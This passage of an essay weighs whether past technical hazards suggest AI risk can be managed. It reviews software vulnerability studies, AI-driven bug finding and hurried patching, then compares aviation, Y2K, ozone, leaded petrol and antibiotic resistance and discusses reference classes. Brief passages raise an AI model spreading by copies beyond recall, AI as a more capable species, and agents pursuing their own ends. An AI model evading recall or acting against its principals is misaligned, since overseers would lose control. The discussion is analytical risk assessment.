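- **By program.** He followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 from their release dates and found no reliable downward trend in any of them.
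- **By year of introduction.** Among the vulnerabilities introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.
- **All together.** Pooling the data exaggerates any decline, because recent programs cannot yet have old vulnerabilities. Even so, it took about two and a half years for people to find half of the supply.

Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. FreeBSD 4.0 had only 39 recorded vulnerabilities, and a real decline could easily go undetected in a sample that small. Rescorla also could not measure how hard people were searching. If more people search each year, discoveries can hold steady while the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities falls.

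He drew a provocative conclusion about publishing vulnerabilities. Announcing one along with its patch leads to attacks on everyone who has not yet installed the patch, at a cost of *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, in which case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before the public ones. If *p* is the chance that an attacker finds it, publishing reduces the expected damage only when

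*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If the supply of vulnerabilities is endless, *p* is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* describes a stockpile of zero-days that gives some idea of *p*. Outsiders had found about 5.7 percent of them after a year and 40 percent over the full 14 years. At the first figure, publishing is justified only if secret attacks do more than sixteen times as much damage as public ones; at the second, one and a half times is enough. These figures come from a single stockpile and count any outside finder, friendly or not. Ozment (2005) also presented evidence that vulnerability hunters independently find the same faults. AI probably makes this more common, since attackers and defenders can now run similar models over the same code,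 and that strengthens the case for publishing and patching.

In the main reply to Rescorla, *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They collected vulnerability reports from the project's security page and four public databases for the seven and a half years from May 1998. They then searched the source code's history to find when each vulnerability had entered the program, rather than relying on the versions listed in a database. Of the 140 vulnerabilities they identified, 87 were already in the first version they studied.

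Reports of those original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Of the seven statistical models tested, one fitted and predicted the data acceptably. By that model's estimate, people were finding an original vulnerability about every 20 days at the start of the period and every 42 days at the end, by which point they had found 68 percent of them. The decline was still slow, since half of the reported original vulnerabilities had lasted at least 2.6 years.

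Ozment and Schechter argued that the index Rescorla used often failed to list old versions of a program, which makes vulnerabilities look newer than they are. Rescorla knew of the problem but thought it would exaggerate a decline, so it cannot easily explain why he found so little of one. Ozment and Schechter could not measure searching effort either, and they sometimes had to count several repairs released together as one, which may have made the decline they found look steeper. They chose OpenBSD partly because failing to find a decline there would have been bad news for less careful projects, but finding one does not similarly imply good news for those projects.

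New code helps reconcile the two studies. Later changes to OpenBSD introduced the other 53 vulnerabilities, so developers were adding vulnerabilities while they removed old ones. In most software, they seem to add them as fast as they remove them. *M-STAR* (2018) examined Debian, a large collection of Linux software, and found that the number of reported vulnerabilities did not fall over time, even for programs that had been stable for years. *Software Security Economics* found no decline in repair rates in three software systems, although most repairs worked the first time. The Linux company Red Hat is a slightly more hopeful case. According to *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025), its growing backlog of security work may be levelling off, and the company could reduce it by maintaining less software.

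Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say they have resolved the dispute with a proof. They wrote a program that starts with 11 vulnerabilities and generates five more every time it runs, so the number grows without limit. The proof is sound but has little to do with the dispute, which is about the faults that programmers accidentally introduce into software they are trying to make safe.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

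On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair important software first. By 22 May, Anthropic said, the model had helped identify more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs, though software makers had not yet made all of them public.

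Mozilla's developers used an earlier Anthropic model to find and fix 22 security faults in one release of the Firefox browser. With an early version of Mythos Preview, they fixed 271 in a later release, according to a Mozilla post quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said the defects were "finite" and that defenders could "finally find them all", as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen.

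It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

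The evidence on discovery was mixed. Across 21 major organisations, newly published vulnerabilities of high or critical severity were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. But Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and older models might have found many of the same faults if someone had paid to run them as widely. The startup AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI thought the clearest gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which vulnerabilities were serious, both of which save human reviewers time.

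The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This fits Holley's claim, since earlier searches seem to have left little for the new model to find. Firefox fits it less well, because developers found far more with the second model than with the first. Neither case is a controlled test, because the amount of searching also differed. Together they suggest that even after one generation of tools has found all the faults it can, the next generation can find more. Holley's claim would gain support if later, stronger models searched Firefox just as hard and found very little.

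Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders a head start, though perhaps a short one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within three weeks and started its own programme for trusted partners in May. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field already moving quickly, with its largest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

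### Repairs in a hurry

Finding vulnerabilities faster helps defenders only if they can repair them as fast. In November 2026 Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times. An executive at another security company told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this itself causes failures.

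A run of outages that month seemed to support this. In the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) list failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), along with a network fault that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

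So far, only the NSA's outage has a clear link to the surge in patching. In October, AI helped to uncover serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not come back up after the resulting patches. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI was not responsible, but did not explain what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Hurried patching is still a plausible explanation for some of the other failures.

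Organisations could once limit this risk by testing patches for a few weeks before installing them, but waiting that long is becoming more dangerous. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to work out which vulnerabilities security patches fixed. Administrators have faced this problem since the Morris worm, but they now have less time. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at repairing faults as it is at exploiting them.

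The security technologist Bruce Schneier had considered in April how the contest might develop. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI to favour defenders of new software, because developers can search for vulnerabilities and remove them before release. Older software is a harder case. Much of it runs in cars, cameras, power grids and chemical plants, often with no team to update it and sometimes with no way to install an update at all. Schneier lists five things that nobody yet knows:

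1. How well AI will find vulnerabilities in commercial software when it cannot see the source code.
2. How much better AI will get at writing secure code.
3. How quickly AI will produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers will install them.
4. How plentiful and how subtle the remaining vulnerabilities are, and how far attackers will work together.
5. Whether attackers will be able to manipulate the defenders' own AI systems.

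In Schneier's most hopeful scenario, AI systems continuously scan a network's software and repair the vulnerabilities they find. Even then, he expects attackers to switch to deceiving users and stealing passwords. Cohen's first virus would be a similar kind of attack, since it needed no software vulnerability.

### How optimists and pessimists read the record

Optimists can accept nearly all of these figures. Kurzweil claimed in 2000 that defences had kept the damage small, not that viruses would disappear. Banks, airlines and hospitals run on software with thousands of known faults, and people still use them because the benefits are much larger than the losses. A wealth manager who spoke to Reuters similarly doubted that occasional outages would change how most people handle their money. Optimists can also argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Anne Neuberger, a former White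 House cybersecurity official who is now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls it a more "valuable friend" to defenders and says it lets companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities. A patch also closes a vulnerability for everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones.

This is a good argument that society can live with insecure software, but a weaker one that engineers have learned to make software secure. People tolerate the present level of harm partly because individual attacks do limited damage and victims can usually recover. A system with the same rate of faults but much worse failures could therefore be intolerable.

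Pessimists start from the fact that nobody has eradicated malware, meaning viruses, worms and other hostile programs. An early version of their argument appeared in a blog post by The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society. The post criticised Michael Anissimov, who wrote about making future AI "friendly" and had admitted that his own blog's server was infected with malware. It argued that nobody who understood the basics would expect to guarantee the behaviour of highly complex software, least of all behaviour as sophisticated as friendliness, and that the survival of malware on simple blogs was a sign of how far off such guarantees were.

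The point about guarantees is reasonable, and Cohen's proof that no virus detector can be perfect gives it some support. But the infected blog is weak evidence. Anissimov said he knew nothing about viruses, and an administrator who did could have erased the server and reinstalled clean software. Malware persists largely because people keep writing it and many owners neglect their machines, so its survival does not show that each infection is hard to cure. The argument also assumes that making an AI system friendly is a harder version of removing malware. If they are different tasks, failure to remove malware is only weak evidence about whether AI can be made friendly. The record does support the narrower worry that remedies can exist for years while many of the people who need them do not use them.

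Some pessimists also use viruses to argue that an AI model would be hard to recall once it had spread. Switching off one server would not remove a trained model that people had copied elsewhere, just as switching off one infected computer does not stop a virus that has already spread. The comparison is less exact when it comes to size, because a virus can be small enough to pass unnoticed, while a large trained model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and will not run on an ordinary laptop. That makes secret copying harder, but it would not help to recall a model whose developer had published its weights.

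## What made other technical hazards solvable?

Software security is a mixed precedent, because engineers have limited the damage but keep finding faults to repair. Optimists can point to technical hazards with better records. Flying has become far safer since the 1960s, the year 2000 arrived without the computer failures that many people feared, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Other hazards have worse records. Some drivers could still buy leaded petrol until 2021, and bacteria keep evolving resistance to antibiotics. Comparing these five cases gives some idea of what makes a hazard solvable.

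### Airline safety

The risk of dying on an airline flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News' *Study*, which reports research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. They measured risk as deaths per passenger boarding, including deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
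| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Passengers in the last period were about 39 times safer than those in the first, but the gains are uneven. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records, and the worst group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best. Their research measures the trend but does not explain it. Barnett credits collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training and the work of safety agencies.

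Two American agencies show how the system of correction works. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require changes by issuing airworthiness directives, and an aircraft that does not comply may not legally fly. Because the agencies are separate, the people investigating a crash are not the people who approved the aircraft.

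In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) uses the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, to show how quickly the aviation industry learns from failures. He recounts that three Comets crashed in the first year, that sales never recovered, and that rival manufacturers studied the failures and built safer jets. He concludes that markets supply safety well when a danger harms customers immediately and visibly.

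Engineers learned less smoothly than that summary suggests. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers, who suspected a fire, made dozens of modifications. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. British investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as flights do, until the metal tore. Metal fatigue had caused the crashes, and the modifications had not addressed it.

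Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor could make the aircraft's software push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. Regulators then grounded the fleet until Boeing had changed the software. In both cases people noticed the failure at once and responded quickly, but the first response was inadequate.

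The time needed for a remedy also varied widely. Investigators explained the Comet crashes within a year. But after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, the United States did not require automatic collision-avoidance equipment on all its large airliners until the end of 1993. Better radar control had reduced the danger in the meantime.

Aviation, the example LeCun used for AI, could afford these mistakes because no crash ever prevented the next investigation.

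### The year 2000 date fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. Such a program would read 2000 as 1900, so it might calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. According to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, programmers expected the fault to disappear as owners replaced their systems. But many owners kept the old programs for decades. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most organisations did nothing until the mid-1990s.

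Programmers could fix the Y2K fault by storing all four digits of the year. A cheaper method, *windowing*, kept the two digits and added a rule for interpreting them. With a pivot year of 30, for example, a program reads 29 as 2029 and 30 as 1930. That works until the program has to handle dates beyond the window. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

Engineers could also set a test computer's clock to 31 December 1999, watch what happened at midnight, correct the program and try again, an advantage that aircraft designers often lack. The US Navy rehearsed the date change with a battle group at sea. The method was still trial and error, but the errors happened in tests, before anyone depended on the result.

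The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), cites an estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $320 billion, by the research company IDC, to $500 billion, by a Newsweek journalist. When the date came, some Medicare payments were late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Owners corrected most faults quickly. The total number of faults is unknown, partly because nobody had much reason to report them. Thirty-two countries told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them.

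People have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary. Sceptics point to countries that prepared late and had little trouble, a result the committee found "somewhat surprising". It suggested that those countries had learned from the early starters, made more repairs in the last two months than outsiders realised, and kept staff ready to take over by hand. These explanations are plausible, but the committee offered them after its own forecast had failed. It also acknowledged that fears about the chips built into machinery had been greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but by the end of 1999 the estimate based on testing was 0.001 percent.

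The committee judged the spending justified, but it was hardly neutral, having held 35 hearings urging people to prepare. A writer for Slate later complained that its report avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent. IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, including $40 billion to $50 billion on the repairs themselves, Computerworld reported. That is between a fifth and a quarter of IDC's figure for total spending, so even this sceptical estimate implies that most of the money was well spent.

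Y2K probably would not have caused civilisation to collapse even without the repairs. Before the date change, economists at the U.S. Department of Commerce expected it to have no lasting effect on total output, although their forecast was for an economy that was already making repairs. The fault was real, since anyone could reproduce it in a test. But it remains uncertain how much damage the unrepaired systems would have done, because nobody can rerun the date change without the repairs.

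No single authority imposed the repairs. The committee thought there was too little time for top-down regulation, except in industries such as finance that governments already regulated closely. Congress instead used the government's purchasing power. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* lists an early law that directed the Defense Department to buy products that could handle the change to 2000. Other laws protected companies that shared information in good faith, and large firms put pressure on their suppliers. The deadline provided much of the remaining pressure, because every owner knew when the fault would occur and that nobody could postpone it.

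### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers had adopted CFCs partly for safety. As Nielsen notes, early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs rarely react with other substances, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it to another oxygen atom, and is then free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, so losing it would harm people everywhere.

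The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, largely based on theory. In 1985, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-destroying chemicals, in September 1987, when scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole and research aircraft were still measuring the chlorine in it. The first version of the treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. After the measurements confirmed the cause, governments strengthened it to a nearly complete ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996 and in poorer ones in 2010.

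Nielsen says that DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before the Montreal Protocol and expected to sell them, so after some hesitation it supported the treaty and other manufacturers followed. He wonders whether every country would have ratified the treaty if DuPont had opposed it. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch.

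Monitoring exposed at least one serious violation. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

Repairing the ozone layer takes much longer than changing a refrigerator, because the chemicals already released last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

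The latest evidence on the ozone hole is mixed. The US atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), reported in November that the year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. It attributed the size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica and still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Kovac (2026), in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, that the hole was healing more slowly than scientists had predicted.

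An exemption in the treaty is also causing trouble. Governments let factories keep using ozone-destroying chemicals as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for other chemicals, because they expected only 0.5 percent to escape and feedstock use to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put typical emissions at 3.6 percent of production. Feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). Reimann and colleagues estimate that, without further measures, these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). Down To Earth dates the delayed recovery to about 2073, much later than WMO's date of 2040 plus seven years, probably because the two dates depend on different measures of recovery. The treaty remains a success,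 but it still needs measurement and correction almost forty years after governments adopted it.

### Leaded petrol

Lead was already known to be poisonous when it was first added to petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. A chemist in the US public health service warned in 1922 that lead from exhaust could collect along busy roads. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and by 1925 more than a dozen workers at the plants that made the additive had died.

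Sales of leaded gasoline stopped while the US Surgeon General held an inquiry in 1925. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the exhaust would slowly poison the public. The Surgeon General's committee spent a few months comparing men who worked with the fuel to men who did not. It found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research, because harm might take longer to appear. For the next forty years, scientists funded by the lead industry did most of that research.

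The deaths in the plants were easy to see and to trace to lead, and manufacturers made the plants safer. The harm to the public from leaded petrol was spread across millions of children who each lost a little mental ability, and no doctor could show that petrol had harmed a particular child. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged the industry's claim that ordinary lead levels were natural, estimating that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

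The US then began removing lead from petrol, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American car makers needed to meet new limits on exhaust. From 1974 the government required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, and it later cut the lead in leaded fuel because of the harm to health. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Alternatives to lead had existed all along. Midgley's own team knew in the 1920s that adding alcohol prevented knocking, but it took much more alcohol than lead, and General Motors could not have profited from a patent on it.

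Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, ninety-nine years after the first warning. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending its use in cars prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, a figure that depends heavily on extrapolation. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. Lead levels in the blood fall once exposure ends, but the effects on a child's brain are largely permanent.

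### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance differs from the other hazards because every antibiotic changes the bacterial population it is used against. If a few bacteria in an infection happen to produce an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, the drug kills their competitors and the survivors multiply. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to others, including other species. Resistance can therefore spread without any planning.

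Scientists knew that bacteria could resist penicillin before most patients had heard of the drug. In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain described a bacterial enzyme that destroyed it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill bacteria would make them resistant. By 1948 more than half of the staphylococcus infections studied at one London hospital were resistant. Chemists designed methicillin to withstand the enzyme, and doctors began to use it around 1960. In 1961 British scientists reported staphylococci that resisted methicillin too.

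The harm from drug resistance is large and easy to see. A 2024 worldwide study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have survived if the same infections had responded to drugs. It forecast more than 39 million such deaths between 2025 and 2050.

Withdrawing a drug sometimes reverses resistance. In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals. In chickens, the share of one gut bacterium resistant to drugs of this type fell from about 73 percent that year to about 6 percent in 2000. In pigs it hardly fell until farmers also cut their use of another antibiotic, because the bacteria carried the genes for resisting both drugs together. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides by about 97 percent during the 1990s, but resistance in the common gut bacterium *E. coli* did not fall.

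Doctors can make adaptation much harder by using several drugs at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an infection contains a billion bacteria, and that one in 100 million can survive drug A and the same proportion can survive drug B. If doctors use only drug A, about ten bacteria will survive. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one in 10^16 bacteria can survive both drugs, so the chance that the infection contains even one such bacterium is about one in ten million.

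Tuberculosis treatment uses this principle. In a British trial in the 1940s, many patients improved on a single drug, streptomycin, and then got worse as resistant bacteria multiplied. Adding a second drug prevented much of the resistance. But when patients stop early or receive only some of the drugs, bacteria can become resistant to one drug at a time, and tuberculosis that resists several drugs is now common in some countries. The method can work against a hazard that adapts, but only if people apply it thoroughly.

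No authority controls how every doctor, farmer and pharmacy in the world uses antibiotics. Each user benefits from taking the drug now, but the resulting resistance harms everyone later. Developing replacements is also a poor business, because health services want to keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria do not adapt to it, and its manufacturer therefore sells little.

### The five cases compared

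The table shows the time from the first specific warning to a remedy that worked widely. Choosing these dates required some judgement because early remedies were often partial.

| Hazard | Time from warning to remedy | Harm in the meantime | Who could impose the remedy | Could people reverse the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crashes | Under a year to explain the Comet crashes; 37 years to require collision-avoidance equipment | Tens of thousands of deaths since 1950, from all causes | National aviation authorities, which can ground aircraft | They could correct the aircraft but not undo the deaths |
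| Year 2000 date fault | 28 years, with most of the work in the last five | Mostly minor faults, plus repairs costing $300 billion to $500 billion | No single body; owners acted under pressure from customers, regulators and the deadline | Yes, usually within days |
| Ozone loss | 13 years to the treaty, 22 to the ban in rich countries | Extra skin cancers and cataracts, with no agreed total | National governments, under a treaty with trade restrictions | Yes, but recovery will take most of this century |
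| Leaded petrol | About 50 years to the first national restrictions, 99 to the last sale for cars | Probably millions of early deaths, and lasting harm to children's brains | National governments | Blood levels recover; harm to the brain largely does not |
| Antibiotic resistance | No lasting remedy after 86 years | More than a million deaths a year | Nobody with authority over all users | Sometimes, and often slowly |

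The three successes had five conditions more or less in common:

1. People could see the harm, or could produce it safely in a test.
2. The people who had to act came to agree on its cause.
3. They had a substitute or a repair that they could afford.
4. Somebody could make reluctant owners and companies comply.
5. The hazard did not respond to the fix.

The successes met some of these conditions only loosely. Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had settled the cause of the hole, although they agreed to a nearly complete ban only afterwards. Y2K had no central enforcer, but a fixed deadline and worried customers had much the same effect. The Comet's engineers settled too early on the wrong cause. Meeting one condition well can apparently compensate for falling short on another.

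The last condition, that the hazard does not adapt to the fix, held more consistently. Metal fatigue does not change in response to a stronger cabin, the calendar did not change in response to Y2K repairs, and chlorine reacts with ozone the same way whatever governments decide. The main exception in aviation is deliberate attack. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that intruders could not break down. In March 2015 such a door helped a different kind of attacker, a Germanwings co-pilot who locked out the captain and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard.

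The harm from leaded petrol was not visible, and for decades people disagreed about the cause. An authority could have acted, since the Surgeon General's inquiry could have led to a ban in 1926, and an alternative existed, though it cost more. The companies that sold lead adapted, although lead itself did not, by paying for research that kept the question open. People with an interest in a hazard can therefore make it harder to remove even when the hazard itself is passive.

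The harm from antibiotic resistance has been visible, and its cause clear, since the 1940s. The problem remains unsolved because no substitute stays effective, no authority governs all the users, and bacteria keep evolving. Computer viruses also keep changing, because their authors respond to each defence. But writing a new antivirus signature takes far less time and money than developing a new antibiotic, which made it easier for defenders to keep up.

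### The part played by worry

In every successful case, people fixed the problem because some of them were worried about it. Molina and Rowland campaigned against CFCs when their evidence was still mostly theoretical. Bemer warned about the Y2K date problem almost three decades early, and in 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of it and pressed President Clinton to put someone in charge of repairs. Aviation authorities employ people whose job is to anticipate how the next crash could happen. Optimists who cite these successes as a reason not to worry about a new hazard are relying on other people to worry enough to fix it.

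Worry alone did not solve these problems. Hamilton and Henderson were right about lead in 1925 but lost the argument for half a century, and Fleming's warning did little to stop the misuse of penicillin. The amount of worry is also not a measure of the danger, as the forecasts for Y2K chips showed.

Nielsen makes the stronger claim that "the worse the anticipated threat", the better people are able to respond, which is close to Kurzweil's belief that deadlier threats draw stronger responses. He cites the ozone treaty, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and clean air laws. But people respond to the threat they anticipate, so a severe danger that they dispute may draw a weaker response than a moderate one that they accept. Nielsen considers the responses to nuclear war and climate change insufficient so far. He expects agreement to be even harder to reach on artificial superintelligence,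 and he thinks some companies are already sowing doubt about the threat out of self-interest, as others did about climate change.

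## What can a record of solved problems prove about a new one?

The argument from computer viruses is an induction from past cases to a new one. People contained viruses and worms, made flying safe and repaired the year 2000 date fault, so they will probably manage AI as well. An induction can be strong but never certain. This one's strength depends on how many past cases there are, how people chose them and how closely AI resembles them.

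### The reference class problem

The *reference class* of a new case is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is. An insurer who wants to know how likely a 50-year-old mountaineer is to die this year could look up the death rate for 50-year-olds or the one for mountaineers. The mountaineer belongs to both classes, and the two rates differ even though both may be accurate. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. A common remedy is to use the narrowest class that still contains enough cases, such as mountaineers aged 45 to 55. That doesn't help with AI systems far more capable than people, because there are no past cases of such systems.

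AI therefore has to go into some wider class, and the estimate changes with the choice.

| Class | Past cases | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Viruses, worms, the year 2000 fault | Faults keep turning up, but the damage stays limited |
| Machines | Aircraft, cars | The risk falls a long way, after decades of deadly failures |
| Weapons | Nuclear and biological arms | Civilisation has survived so far, with no guarantee that it will continue to |
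| A more capable species | The spread of humans across the world | Many less capable species die out |

*Four lenses on AI risks*, an essay on the technological progress blog The Roots of Progress, proposes two more classes. One is complex systems such as financial markets, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning. The other is agents who act on someone else's behalf, such as an employee who chases a bonus at the company's expense.

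People who compare AI to the same class of past problems can still draw opposite lessons from it. Kurzweil found the history of software security reassuring. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, calls the safety and security of modern software "abysmal" and takes this as a bad sign for intelligent systems. They differ because Kurzweil looks at the damage to society, while Yampolskiy looks at the faults in the software.

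The species comparison has its own weaknesses. Nobody designed humans to be useful to mammoths, and mammoths had no say in whether humans arrived, whereas AI developers choose what to build, test it and can decline to release it. But unlike the other classes, the species comparison involves a newcomer that plans better than those already there.

### What twenty survivals would show

Suppose, purely for illustration, that people have faced 20 serious technological hazards and that none of them ended civilisation. The observed frequency of disaster is zero, but few people would conclude that the next hazard carries no risk at all. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. It adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary survival to the record, so the chance of disaster at the next hazard is

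(0 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

Laplace derived the rule by assuming that every possible chance of disaster, *p*, from 0 to 1, was equally likely beforehand. The probability of surviving 20 hazards in a row is (1 − *p*)^20, which falls as *p* rises. Weighting each value of *p* by that probability and taking the average gives a 1/22 chance of disaster from the next hazard.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, because twenty cases are too few to overturn a firm opinion in either direction. Before the first hazard, Laplace's rule gives a one-half chance of disaster, which most people would find absurdly high. Someone who thinks such disasters are rare could start from one imaginary disaster in 100 imaginary cases. After 20 survivals, that person's estimate is 1/120, or about 0.8 percent, hardly lower than the 1 percent they began with.

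Another method, which requires no starting estimate of *p*, is to calculate how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. If each hazard had a 14 percent chance of ending in disaster, people would survive 20 in a row only about one time in twenty. Statisticians call 14 percent the 95 percent upper bound. A clean record of 20 would be surprising if *p* were any higher, but not if it were 5 or 10 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 299 survivals in a row.

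Laplace's rule assumes that each case carries the same chance of disaster and that one outcome does not affect another. If each of the roughly 2,000 early DOS viruses counts as a hazard that civilisation survived, the rule gives a risk of 1 in 2,002, but none of those viruses could have ended civilisation, however badly the defenders had done. If only three of the 20 hazards could have ended civilisation, the relevant record has three cases, and the rule gives one in five. That figure is high because three cases provide very little evidence, so it is no reason to believe the risk is really 20 percent.

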